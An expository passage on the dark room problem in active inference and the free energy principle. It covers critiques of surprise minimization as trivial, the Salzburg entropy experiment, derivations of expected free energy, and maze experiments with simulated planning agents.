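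An adjustable preference lasts longer the more past observations it is based on. Bruineberg and colleagues let their simulated agent learn its map by counting what it observes, and the two-room agent can learn its model in the same way. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 100 past observations, one of them dark and the other 99 spread evenly over the eight lively ones, or about 12.4 each. Darkness then has the same probability as before, 0.01. If the agent is locked in the dark and adds each new observation to the count, darkness reaches a count of 13 after twelve observations. That is more than any lively observation has, so the agent would stay even if someone opened the door. With a starting weight of 10,000, this happens at the 1,138th dark observation. An agent that was free to go would have left long before, so the risk of learning to prefer darkness is greatest for an agent that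 cannot leave at first or that starts its life in the dark. SMiRL agents refit their whole model to experience, so they have no fixed preference to prevent this.

Defenders disagree about how fixed the preferences are. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that goal priors "are fixed and do not depend on sensory input". In the dialogue, Friston says that prior beliefs are part of the model and that the agent updates them to minimize free energy. The two statements are compatible if the updating happens mainly over evolutionary time, but that would mean a creature's experience during its lifetime barely changes its basic preferences.

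The Gaussian formula for free energy gives one way to do this. Suppose a body expects a temperature of 37 °C and its sensors report 35 °C. If the expectation is a hundred times more precise than the signal (its variance is a hundred times smaller), the best guess is 36.98 °C. Nearly all of the error then lies between the guess and the signal, and the body can remove it by warming itself. If the signal is a hundred times more precise, the best guess is 35.02 °C, and the error at the sensors almost disappears, leaving little for action to correct. High precision thus turns a prediction into a goal, as it did for the simulated agent that moved like a Lorenz attractor. The drawback is that the cold body misjudges its own temperature. Bruineberg and colleagues' grid agent avoids this problem because it stores preferences about future observations separately from its beliefs about where it is now.

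In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark give the case that best shows what the reply requires. An animal in a famine has low blood sugar day after day. If it learned from this that low blood sugar is normal, it would stop being surprised and stop looking for food. They propose that the animal keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout the famine, because evolution has built in some bodily predictions with high precision.

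They do not claim that every preference is this firm, or that any is absolute. A child who sees herself as a math whiz and then does badly may revise the expectation, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily outweigh those about the body. Because firmness can vary even within one person, a theorist who wants to predict who will leave the dark room needs to know how precise each expectation is before seeing what the person does.

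## Do prior expectations explain behaviour or only redescribe it?

A creature that expects light will leave a dark room to reduce its surprise. Critics of Friston's reply mostly accept this but ask what the expectation explains. If a theorist may choose the expectation after watching the creature leave, saying that it expected light adds little to saying that it left.

### Turning rewards into expectations

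A designer can turn a model's probabilities into rewards by taking logarithms, and the conversion also runs the other way. Take any reward r(o) for each outcome o, and let the agent's model give that outcome the probability

m(o) = exp(r(o))/Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(o)).

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In natural units, the surprise of an outcome is then

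−ln m(o) = ln Z − r(o).

Suppose someone's evening can turn out in three ways.

| Outcome | Reward | exp(r) | Probability in the model | Surprise (natural units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting in the dark | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| A meal | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| A walk outside | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Each surprise is 2.41 minus the reward, so the average surprise of any plan is 2.41 minus its expected reward. The plan with the least average surprise is the one with the most expected reward. A sure meal and a coin flip between the walk and the dark both have an expected reward of 1 and an average surprise of 1.41, so a reward maximizer and a surprise minimizer are equally indifferent between them. (The match requires plans with the same number of steps, because every extra step adds another ln Z to the total.)

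Swapping the first and last rewards describes a recluse who loves the dark. The model then gives darkness a probability of 0.67, and the recluse also minimizes surprise by staying in. A surprise minimizer with a suitable model can match any choice a reward maximizer makes. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) contrasts reinforcement learning, which typically uses an external reward signal, with active inference, which instead uses a "preference distribution" encoding the states the agent desires. This difference may change how the agent's preferences are represented without changing its choices.

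Surprise minimization of this kind still excludes some behaviour. If a person consistently prefers the walk to the meal, the meal to the dark and the dark to the walk, no assignment of surprise values to the three options can account for those preferences. But reward maximization excludes them too. Any prediction unique to surprise minimization has to come from a restriction on the model or from a different score.

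The divergence score is one such candidate, because it subtracts the entropy of the outcomes and so favours plans whose outcomes vary. In the table, a sure walk has an average surprise of 0.41 and no entropy, so it scores 0.41. A coin flip between the walk and the meal has an average surprise of 0.91 and an entropy of 0.69, so it scores about 0.21. The divergence minimizer takes the coin flip, although its expected reward is 1.5 and the sure walk's is 2. Doubling all three rewards doesn't change a reward maximizer's choices, but the sure walk then scores 0.14 and the coin flip 0.45, so the divergence minimizer switches to the sure walk. The divergence score therefore yields predictions of its own, but only once the theorist has specified the strength of the preferences as well as their order.

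### An experiment with hungry students

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, looked for this preference for varied outcomes in 20 students at the University of Salzburg, who had agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours beforehand. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept the six in the middle of that student's ranking so that nobody would choose a lottery just to win a favourite. The student then made 300 choices between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks with an equal chance of being the prize. At the end, the researchers picked one of these choices at random and gave the student a snack from the chosen lottery.

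In half of the trials, the two lotteries had nearly the same expected utility (the average value to the student of the possible prizes) but different numbers of snacks. Someone who maximizes expected utility should choose almost at random in these trials, while someone who minimizes the divergence should tend to choose the lottery with more snacks.

In a regression that also included expected utility and risk, 16 of the 20 students tended to choose the lottery with higher entropy, 14 of them significantly, though three significantly favoured lower entropy. The researchers then fitted two versions of a decision model that differed only in whether they included entropy. In trials where only the version with entropy clearly favoured one lottery, students chose that lottery 75% of the time.

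The formal comparison used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. In the paper's convention, a score nearer zero is better. When each student had an individual precision, meaning how strictly choices follow the model's scores, the version with entropy totalled −4,680 across all students and the version without it −4,957. When all students shared one precision, the totals were −5,171 and −5,167, practically a tie. One student accounts for about two thirds of the gap in the first comparison, but the researchers' method limits the influence of outliers and still strongly favoured entropy with individual precision. The version with entropy fitted 15 of the 20 students better.

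In a second experiment, without food, nineteen students chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw a square in one colour from the set they had picked. They too preferred the larger sets.

The paper's title overstates this result. By the conversion above, minimizing average surprise alone is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, so the losing version was a surprise minimizer too. The other version won because of its entropy term, which favours more varied and less predictable outcomes. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* interprets the same experiment more mildly, calling surprise minimization an extension of utility maximization.

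Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that a utility model could include a bonus for entropy, but reply that the bonus would be ad hoc, whereas their theory requires it. This is a reasonable defence, since the divergence formula did commit them to a prediction that could have failed. But entropy depended only on how many snacks a lottery contained, so a simple liking for more items on the screen would produce the same choices. Although Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open, the students had no later choice to make, because chance picked the snack.

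The experiment also did not fix the expectations in advance. The regression used the ratings that students gave after their 300 choices, because these matched their behaviour better than the earlier ratings did. And the researchers measured what each student liked instead of deriving it from a principle about survival. Similarly, to explain why a person leaves a dark room, the theory would need the person's preference for light as an input.

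Sumiya and Katahira (2020) also add surprise to utility theory, but with the opposite sign. In *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, they propose that surprise lowers the value of an outcome, so people should avoid risky options that often surprise them. They define surprise as the size of the gap between predicted and actual reward, which differs from surprisal. Their model does not directly contradict the Salzburg result, but it shows how easily a reward-based theory can incorporate such effects.

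### Self-prediction and self-reinforcement

In *The Dark Room Problem*, a short article published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in May 2020, the Johns Hopkins University psychologists Sun and Firestone develop the worry about triviality through a historical comparison. They accept that Friston's reply gives people a reason to leave the room, but they fear that the theory loses its content as a result.

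They draw a comparison with behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all human behaviour. In a 1959 review, the linguist Noam Chomsky listed activities that nobody seems to reward, such as talking to oneself or imitating the sound of a car. Skinner explained such activities by saying that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that this was either false, because talking to oneself may not be rewarding, or trivially true, because "self-reinforcement" could account for any behaviour.

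Sun and Firestone see the same dilemma for self-prediction. If people don't predict how long they will stay in rooms, the reply is false. If theorists may always posit such a prediction, they can also say that people dance because they predict they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. Nothing anyone does could then count against the theory.

Van de Cruys and colleagues replied that ordinary psychology is just as circular when it explains charity by saying that people want to act charitably. They argue that their own theory can do better because it describes how goals arise. Repeating an action makes the corresponding prediction more precise, which is how habits form, and people also adopt expectations from their parents and peers. The researchers also claim that the theory is "highly testable" because, once a theorist specifies an organism,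 its niche and its initial expectations, everything else the organism does must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

The counter-charge is partly fair, because "she wanted to" explains as little as "she predicted she would" if the only evidence for the want is the act. Either account becomes informative when a researcher can establish the mental state independently of the act. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention placebo treatments, where patients' confident expectation of relief reduces their pain, and the effect changes when experimenters alter that confidence. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, since the experimenters set the expectation themselves. However, the patients presumably also want relief, so the placebo effect does not show that expectations can replace desires.

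In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone question the claim by Van de Cruys and colleagues that agents are "optimistic", in the sense that they predict favourable outcomes. Different people find different outcomes favourable. A sociable person's optimistic prediction might be a feast with friends, while an ascetic's might be a day of meditation alone. The difference seems to lie in what the two people desire, and the theory was supposed to do without desire. Sun and Firestone also do not think evolution can settle what counts as favourable, since the ascetic acts against evolved drives.

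Sun and Firestone add a problem about predictions people hope will fail. Someone going out for the evening may predict that they will drink too much, and so carry less cash and ask friends to watch them. If predictions work as goals, this prediction should make the person drink more, and friends who heard it should encourage the drinking to keep their own prediction errors low. A defender could reply that the person really predicts something else, such as "I will drink too much or take steps to prevent it". Sun and Firestone think this reply either requires people to be badly mistaken about their own predictions or leaves the theorist free to choose whichever alternative fits. The reply also does not explain why a voter who expects a favoured candidate to lose does not canvass for the opponent.

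### Learned expectations and innate ones

Another difficulty is where the expectations come from. If they come from experience, an occupant who stays in the dark for long learns to expect darkness, as the two-room agent did after twelve observations. Hunger may not drive the occupant out, because its course is easy to learn. Sun and Firestone quote Klein, who imagines lying with his eyes shut and correctly predicting, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If evolution sets the expectations and experience cannot change them, the occupant leaves, but the expectations then function much like desires.

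A thirsty person who predicts drinking but is not drinking can remove the error by finding water or, often more easily, by ceasing to predict drinking. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precise predictions about the body's position and movement are especially able to set muscles moving, and that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise its predictions. The first point explains how a prediction moves an arm. But some further expectation must favour reaching for the glass over giving up on it, and a critic can ask where that expectation came from.

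If the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" could never be revised, it could explain why thirsty people drink, but not why they stop when they learn that the water is unsafe or when they begin a religious fast. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe this conflict in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* and credit it to later work by Klein. The prediction has to resist evidence to explain action, but it has to give way to evidence to explain how people learn that something is no longer worth doing.

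An exception for contaminated water would cover only that case. The agent could not revise the prediction by ordinary Bayesian updating, because hours of thirst without a drink would then count as evidence against it. It would need a rule covering every circumstance in which revision is allowed, and nobody is born with a rule about fasting rituals. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the hunger striker's case well enough as a temporary shift of precision, but they do not say what rule governs the shift, so a theorist could not use it to predict who will fast.

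Experience can also supply an agent's goals if somebody arranges that experience. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues in which the agent first observed the correct sequence of events without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. These learned expectations worked as goals because the researchers had shown the agent only the correct sequence, and an agent raised in a dark room would have learned different expectations by the same method.

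Junker and colleagues think the debate has treated two theories as one. In what they call optimistic predictive processing, one set of predictions both describes the world and drives action, and the conflict over revisability applies to this theory. In preference predictive processing, which scores plans by expected free energy, the agent keeps separate tables for its beliefs about what it will observe in each state, its beliefs about where its actions lead, and the outcomes it prefers.

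Their example is an agent that prefers to see red and finds only blue. It correctly learns that its world is blue but still prefers red. Its beliefs and preferences are separate, as Hume's account of motivation requires. Such an agent would not come to prefer the dark by living in it. Keeping beliefs and preferences in separate tables would also account for the pessimistic drinker, who can forecast a bad evening and prefer a sober one.

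A textbook on active inference resists this reading, describing an agent's preference for a course of action as "simply a belief about what it expects to do". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution. Whether a distribution acts as a belief or a desire depends on how the agent uses it, and the agent uses this one to select plans without revising it to fit the facts. Their argument is convincing about the function of the preferences. It also fits the fact that rewards and expectations can be converted into each other, since a table of preferred outcomes holds the same information as a table of rewards, up to a constant. This answers the objection, but it means the theory can no longer claim to explain action with predictions alone.

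### Baltieri and Buckley on accurate models

Another response rejects the assumption that agents should encode accurate models of the world. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) studied a simulated agent and concluded that the paradox arises mainly from this long-standing assumption. They regard it as a legacy of cognitivism, which treats thinking as computation on internal representations.

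Average surprise is the sum of entropy and mismatch, which shows why the assumption matters. If the agent's task is to model each place accurately, learning removes the mismatch everywhere, and the dark room is least surprising because its entropy is lowest. If the model instead serves to guide action, it can stay wrong about the present while the agent reduces the mismatch by changing its surroundings. For example, a thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 15 °C turns on the heating. If its setting adjusted to match the room, the setting would be a more accurate model of the room, but the heating would never turn on.

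Allowing a good agent's model to contain errors weakens the objection that experience should make darkness expected, because the agent no longer has to learn everything it could from its surroundings. It does less to answer the objection that the explanation is trivial. Requiring accuracy at least ties a model to the facts. A theorist who drops that requirement needs another way to determine which errors the model should contain, as a person does for a thermostat by setting the dial.

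There are also limits to how far inaccurate predictions can drive action. In a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein discusses the view that people perceive the content of their brain's best current prediction. If people also acted by predicting that they had already reached their goal, they would hallucinate the goal and then move towards it, which he calls absurd. He notes that predictions about actions would avoid this, because the organism could then represent both its problem and its progress accurately.

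### Frameworks and mechanisms

In *Curious Inferences*, the second reply in the 2020 exchange, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, Millidge and two colleagues rely on expected free energy, a long-term quantity that makes an agent seek information now in order to be less surprised later. They argue that this avoids triviality because researchers can write the quantity in several forms and test which one best describes behaviour, for instance in eye movements. They say that the free energy principle itself "is a framework, not a testable hypothesis", and that it should be judged by how many testable hypotheses it produces. They concede that the approach will perhaps not explain rollercoaster rides and poetry reading in detail.

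Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues never say whether an agent minimizes expected free energy over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, so a theorist could fit almost any result by choosing the period. Some behaviour seems hard to explain over any period, such as replaying a familiar song or a terminally ill patient's last big trip. Sun and Firestone also point out that reinforcement, as a framework, is not a falsifiable hypothesis either. But the claim that reinforcement accounts for everything people do was falsifiable, and they want the corresponding claim about prediction to be tested in the same way.

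Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) reach a similar verdict from the philosophy of science in *Testable or bust*. They argue that predictive processing has become a universal modelling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom, so researchers should stop presenting it as a unifying theory and treat it as a computational framework that may inform theories.

In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein makes the harsher argument that solutions to the dark-room problem within predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. The free energy principle might avoid both problems, but only as a highly idealized model that is literally false of the world. In a note, he compares a theory with a single principle to a very small universal Turing machine, an abstract computer with few states and symbols. Such a machine can compute anything computable, but the programmer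 has to encode the inputs in a complicated way. Similarly, when the single rule "minimize surprise" covers every behaviour, the detail has to go into the expectations.

Klein also questions Friston's tautology that what exists is well adapted. An animal can exist without being well adapted, since a change in the environment can leave it sterile but alive. Natural selection requires that surviving animals differ in how well they reproduce, and Klein finds very little about reproduction in the free energy principle.

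In his 2020 comment on the exchange, Klein argues that capturing a phenomenon mathematically, however precisely, is not enough to identify its mechanism. Even if rewards can be converted into expectations that fit the same choices, the two descriptions may apply to brains that are wired differently. He therefore examines the drawbacks of sending only prediction errors up through the brain. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that your prediction was wrong, your brain needs many guesses to arrive at "elephant", and that delay would be dangerous if the animal were a charging lion. If the signal is rich enough to specify the elephant, the brain could have sent that information directly and saved the bandwidth used for the prediction.

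Klein accepts that predictive models succeed in some areas, such as motor control and early vision, where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. He thinks their defenders still have to show that motivation is another such area.

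## Expected free energy and the value of information

An animal whose model favours food, light and company has a reason to leave a dark room. Those expectations explain less well why it would look behind a door when it already has all three. Active inference explains this curiosity with expected free energy, which scores a plan by how much the agent would learn from it as well as by how well it satisfies the agent's preferences. A simple calculation shows how much the value of learning helps keep an agent out of the dark room. Theorists disagree about whether minimizing free energy justifies including that value.

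### Scoring observations that have not arrived

The farmer could work out the variational free energy of a poor harvest because the harvest had already come in. In spring, the farmer must decide whether to fertilize the field before there is a harvest to observe. *Generalised free energy and active inference* states formally that an agent can hold beliefs about future hidden states, but can evaluate the terms that depend on outcomes only for the past and present.

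The agent can get round this by predicting which observations might follow each plan, scoring each one, and averaging the scores, weighted by how likely the observations are. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that "expected" refers to this average. In the standard scheme, the agent then chooses a plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), where G is the plan's expected free energy. If one plan's G is one natural unit lower than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

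The number of plans is a practical obstacle. With four actions and ten steps there are more than a million, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues mention two ways to avoid scoring them all: searching the tree of possible actions selectively, and working backwards from the end of the plan.

### Two forms of the score

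As before, x is an observation and z its hidden cause. For a given plan, q(x, z) is the joint distribution that the agent predicts, and g(x) is the probability that its prior preferences give to observation x. One form of expected free energy is

G = D(q(x)‖g(x)) + Σ q(z) H(q(x|z)).

The first term, risk, is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Schwartenbeck and colleagues used this divergence to score plans. The second term, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observation if it knew the cause, averaged over causes. Ambiguity is high for the static of the noisy TV.

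The other form is

G = −Σ q(x) D(q(z|x)‖q(z)) − Σ q(x) log g(x).

The first sum is the expected information gain, the average amount by which the observation would change the agent's belief about the cause. The second part, including its minus sign, is the average surprise of the predicted observations under the agent's preferences, so it falls as the plan satisfies those preferences better. Authors often call the two quantities epistemic value and pragmatic (or extrinsic) value.

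The two forms agree, and a few steps show why. Risk is a divergence, so it splits into

risk = −H(q(x)) − Σ q(x) log g(x).

Adding ambiguity gives

G = −[H(q(x)) − Σ q(z) H(q(x|z))] − Σ q(x) log g(x).

Bayes' rule gives q(z|x)/q(z) = q(x|z)/q(x). Taking logarithms and averaging over observations and causes turns the left side into the expected information gain and the right side into the expression in square brackets, so the two are equal and the second form follows.

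This proof requires every q to come from a single joint distribution. Champion and colleagues warn that papers on active inference often mix factors from the agent's generative model with factors from its approximate beliefs and then apply Bayes' rule, which need not hold for such a mixture. If the agent's belief after an observation is approximate, the two forms differ by the error in that belief.

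*Inferring What to Do (And What Not to)* also shows algebraically that exploration and exploitation overlap, because the entropy of the predicted observations, H(q(x)), appears in both the information gain and the risk. Adding an information bonus to the risk would count that entropy twice.

### Food on the left or the right

Suppose food is equally likely to be on an agent's left or right. The agent can stay in the dark, where it always observes "dark", or look at a sign that shows which side the food is on. Its preferences assign probability c to observing "dark" and (1 − c)/2 to each of the sign's two possible readings.

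Staying in the dark teaches the agent nothing, so its score is only the surprise of darkness:

dark room: G = −log₂ c.

Either sign has a surprise of −log₂[(1 − c)/2], or 1 − log₂(1 − c). But the sign takes the agent from even odds to certainty, an information gain of 1 bit, which cancels the 1:

sign: G = −log₂(1 − c).

Writing expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity gives the same results. The sign has no ambiguity because it is never wrong, and its risk is −log₂(1 − c). The dark room also has no ambiguity, and its risk is −log₂ c.

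The agent chooses the dark room when c > 1 − c, or c > ½. Without the information term, it would choose the dark room when c > (1 − c)/2, or c > ⅓. Once the agent knows the side, a second look provides no new information, so the threshold returns to ⅓.

An agent with no preferences among the three possible observations gives each a probability of ⅓. Bruineberg and colleagues' preference-free agent had no reason to leave a dark room as long as its score counted only ambiguity. When the score includes information gain, looking at the sign scores 1 bit better than staying in the dark. After the agent has looked once, the two options score the same.

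The table adds two other things the agent might look at, with c set to 0.4. One is a faulty sign that is right nine times in ten. The other is a screen that shows one of the two signs at random.

| Option | Average surprise | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Sign, side unknown | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
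| Sign, side known | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Faulty sign, side unknown | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.21 |
| Random screen, side unknown | 1.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.74 |

In every row, average surprise minus information gain equals risk plus ambiguity. The agent looks at the sign once, because 0.74 is less than 1.32, then goes into the dark room and stays there, because 1.32 is less than 1.74. For any c between ⅓ and ½, curiosity delays the dark room by only one look, because after that the agent has nothing left to learn.

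A changing world can supply more to learn. Suppose the food switches sides with a probability of 1 in 20 each minute, and the agent scores one look at a time. With c at 0.4, looking is worthwhile whenever the agent's uncertainty about the side exceeds 0.42 bits, which happens when it is less than about 92% sure. One minute after a look, it is 95% sure and stays in the dark. After two minutes, it is 90.5% sure and looks again. The agent therefore checks the sign every two minutes and otherwise stays in the dark.

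The table also shows that the ambiguity term makes the random screen unattractive, which guards against the noisy TV, but cannot count against a dark room, whose ambiguity is zero. This matters because published formulas for expected free energy have differed. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* traces one version to an appendix that defines it as the entropy of observations given the states of the environment, which is the ambiguity term alone. Under that version, nothing can score better than a dark room, although a perfectly reliable sign can tie with it.

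### Does curiosity follow from free energy?

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct the usual argument for expected free energy as a proof by contradiction. Under the free energy principle, everything about an agent must minimize free energy, including its beliefs about which plans it will follow. If the agent did not believe that its plans would minimize future free energy, it would choose plans that fail to do so, and the principle would not describe it. The argument needs a definition of future free energy, and its defenders assume that expected free energy is the right one.

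Millidge and colleagues look for the natural candidate by listing what variational free energy does. It measures the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its generative model, and it is an upper bound on surprise. Keeping both properties, they arrive at what they call the free energy of the future. In the notation used here, with g(x, z) = g(x) q(z|x) as a model biased towards the preferred observations, the two quantities are

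free energy of the future = Σ q(x, z) log [q(z|x)/g(x, z)]

expected free energy = Σ q(x, z) log [q(z)/g(x, z)].

The free energy of the future and the expected free energy differ only in the numerator, which is the agent's belief after the observation in the first and its belief before the observation in the second. The expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. On this analysis, curiosity comes from the choice to subtract information gain.

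For an agent with exact beliefs, the free energy of the future equals the average surprise in the table, so an agent that minimized it would choose the dark room whenever c exceeded ⅓. Expected free energy is also no longer an upper bound on surprise. With exact beliefs, it is never larger than average surprise (for the sign it is 1 bit smaller), and minimizing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the quantity it bounds.

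Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split this quantity into an accuracy term and the information gain, which is added here instead of subtracted, so gaining information appears to raise the free energy. In the left-or-right example, however, looking at the sign improves the accuracy term by the same 1 bit, so the two cancel and the agent ignores information instead of avoiding it. Whether the agent would avoid information in general depends on what the theorist holds fixed, but it isn't curious in either case.

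Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants, both as joint distributions over observations and causes. It contains the same information gain as expected free energy, and it reduces to ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can use one quantity for perceiving and planning. When the agent's beliefs are exact, it equals the risk column of the table. The random screen then scores 0.74, as good as the working sign, and keeps that score however long the agent watches. The cause is an extra push towards states whose observations are uncertain. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge this push and describe it as another exploratory term, but it would be a weakness in a room with a noisy TV.

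They suspect that a well-founded account of exploration has to model several connected time steps, including how the agent will learn and use what it learns, but they do not conclude that agents should stop using expected free energy. Extending the example supports their suspicion. Suppose that after the first step the agent goes left or right and finds either food, to which its preferences give a probability of 0.9, or nothing, to which they give 0.1. A blind guess leads to an average surprise of 1.74 bits and following the sign leads to 0.15, so looking at the sign first reduces later surprise by about 1.6 bits. If the agent can plan to go wherever the sign points, then even without an information term it prefers the dark room at the first step only when c exceeds 0.6.

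An agent that minimizes surprise over time can therefore have a motive to look, as Seth and colleagues held, if it can use what it sees. By contrast, the information term in expected free energy assigns a value of 1 bit to reading the sign even if the agent will never go near the food.

### Defences and later derivations

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* defends expected free energy on the grounds that it combines Bayesian decision theory, which prescribes the action with the best expected outcome, with optimal experimental design, which prescribes the most informative experiment. If no plan can teach the agent anything, minimizing expected free energy amounts to maximizing expected reward, once rewards are converted into expectations. If the agent likes all observations equally, it chooses the most informative plan. When both matter, the agent trades one bit of preference for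 one bit of information, a rate that neither older theory sets. The paper also claims that planning emerges once a theorist adopts a prior favoring plans with low expected free energy, but that choice of prior still has to be justified.

Champion and colleagues discuss a 2023 defence by Friston and colleagues that begins from the physics of systems that persist. In a system with almost no random fluctuations, observations reveal states almost perfectly, so ambiguity nearly vanishes and the different versions of expected free energy coincide. For discrete states, this requires each state to produce its own distinct observation. The left-or-right example does not meet this condition, because the agent observes "dark" whichever side the food is on. More generally, the defence covers worlds in which nothing is hidden, where an agent has little need to explore. Friston and colleagues keep the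 ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations, but a dark room is one such situation.

Champion and colleagues then ask which version of the score anyone has derived from something more basic. They find a derivation in the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which starts from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. It leads to a version with preferences over states instead of observations:

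G = D(q(z)‖g(z)) + Σ q(z) H(q(x|z)).

This is an upper bound on the observation version. The information-gain form follows from the observation version but not from the bound, and Champion and colleagues know of no rigorous justification for the observation version.

The difference affects behaviour. Suppose a state-based agent can look at the sign or at a blank, well-lit wall, and likes being in front of either equally, regardless of where the food is. Both options have the same risk and neither is ambiguous, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though only the sign would tell it where the food is. The version with the better foundation therefore lacks the curiosity that the example relied on.

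Converting one version into the other can also fail. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, which fits a sign that is right only 60% of the time. Whatever the agent prefers about where the food is, such a sign will read "left" between 40% and 60% of the time. If the agent prefers to see "left" 80% of the time, no preference about the food's location can match, because the left side would need a probability of 2 and the right side −1. Champion and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in working programs, which normally use only one kind of preference.

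Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, try to recover expected free energy from variational free energy itself. An earlier version, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), called the result the "Expected Free Energy Theorem". They start with the agent's generative model of the future and multiply it by its preferences and by three "epistemic priors". The first favours plans that could lead to many different states. The second favours states with unambiguous observations, and the third favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the fixed features, or parameters, of its world. Minimizing the variational free energy of this enlarged model then means minimizing

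average G + complexity,

where complexity is the cost of moving beliefs away from the generative model. Their G contains risk over states, ambiguity, and a reward called novelty, which is the expected information gain about parameters.

With this derivation, an agent can plan using the same kind of inference it uses to perceive, without a special search procedure. The derivation does not settle the question, raised by Millidge and colleagues, of why an agent should subtract information gain. Curiosity comes from the epistemic priors, which Nuijten and colleagues chose to produce the terms of G, so the question becomes why an agent should hold those priors. They are also unusual, since they depend on beliefs the agent is still working out.

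### Mazes with a clue and a safe retreat

Nuijten and colleagues tested epistemic priors by comparing a full objective that included them with two that did not. The plain objective consisted only of free energy with preferences, and the corrected one added a term that stops the planner from assuming that chance events will turn out in its favor. In a T-shaped maze, a reward lay in the left or right arm, and a cue in a side location revealed which. Over 200 episodes, the agent with the full objective visited the cue every time and always found the reward. The other two agents never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes, about as often as they would by guessing.

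The places in this maze without a cue gave random observations, so they resembled static more than darkness, and an agent that minimized ambiguity alone would also have preferred the cue. A second environment, the Reactivity Maze, comes closer to the dark-room problem because it has a safe place that the agent can never leave. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the correct one of two goals, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and 0.33 for ending in the safe place. A parameter controlled how reliably the agent moved. At its highest setting, movement was certain, and at lower settings, each move risked dropping the agent into the safe place. A cue revealed the correct goal, but visiting it took one of the few available steps, and the agent's model also gave that action a slightly lower prior probability.

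The table gives the results of 200 episodes for the three objectives and for two established active-inference planners. One, Sophisticated Inference, accounts for what the agent would believe and do after each possible observation. The other scores fixed sequences of actions by their expected free energy.

| Method | Visited cue | Reached correct goal | Ended in safe place | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
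| Full objective | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 94% | 6% | 0.96 |
| Fixed sequences | 66% | 61% | 21% | 0.56 |
| Corrected objective | 0% | 17% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Plain objective | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |

The agent with the plain objective retreated to the safe place every time. This is sensible for an agent that does not expect to learn anything, because guessing between the goals has an average reward of 0. The agent with fixed sequences included the value of information in its score, but still ended in the safe place in about a fifth of the episodes. Nuijten and colleagues explain that a planner of this kind commits to every later action in advance, so it cannot count on responding to the cue and undervalues the visit. To value the visit properly, the agent has to foresee how it will use the information, as in the two-step version of the food example.

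They conclude that reliable information-seeking requires epistemic priors. Their experiments show this for the objectives they compared, but a reward-maximizing planner whose later moves depended on what it had seen would also visit both cues, since the cue in the T-maze raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.

The priors made no difference to success in the third environment, DoorKey. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a six-by-six grid while seeing only the three-by-three area around it. Over 100 episodes, it succeeded 89% of the time with either the full or the corrected objective, and 4% of the time with the plain one. The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, so it never had to give up progress to learn something. It took slightly longer with the full objective, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3.

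### Agents that learn their own models

The agents in those mazes received a description of how their world works. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) trained agents that had to learn this themselves, using neural networks. They note in a footnote that they minimized the free energy of the expected future, not expected free energy. Their agents saw the true state of the environment at every step, so the agents could gain information only about how the environment responds to actions. The researchers treated reward as another observation and gave the agents a preferred distribution over it.

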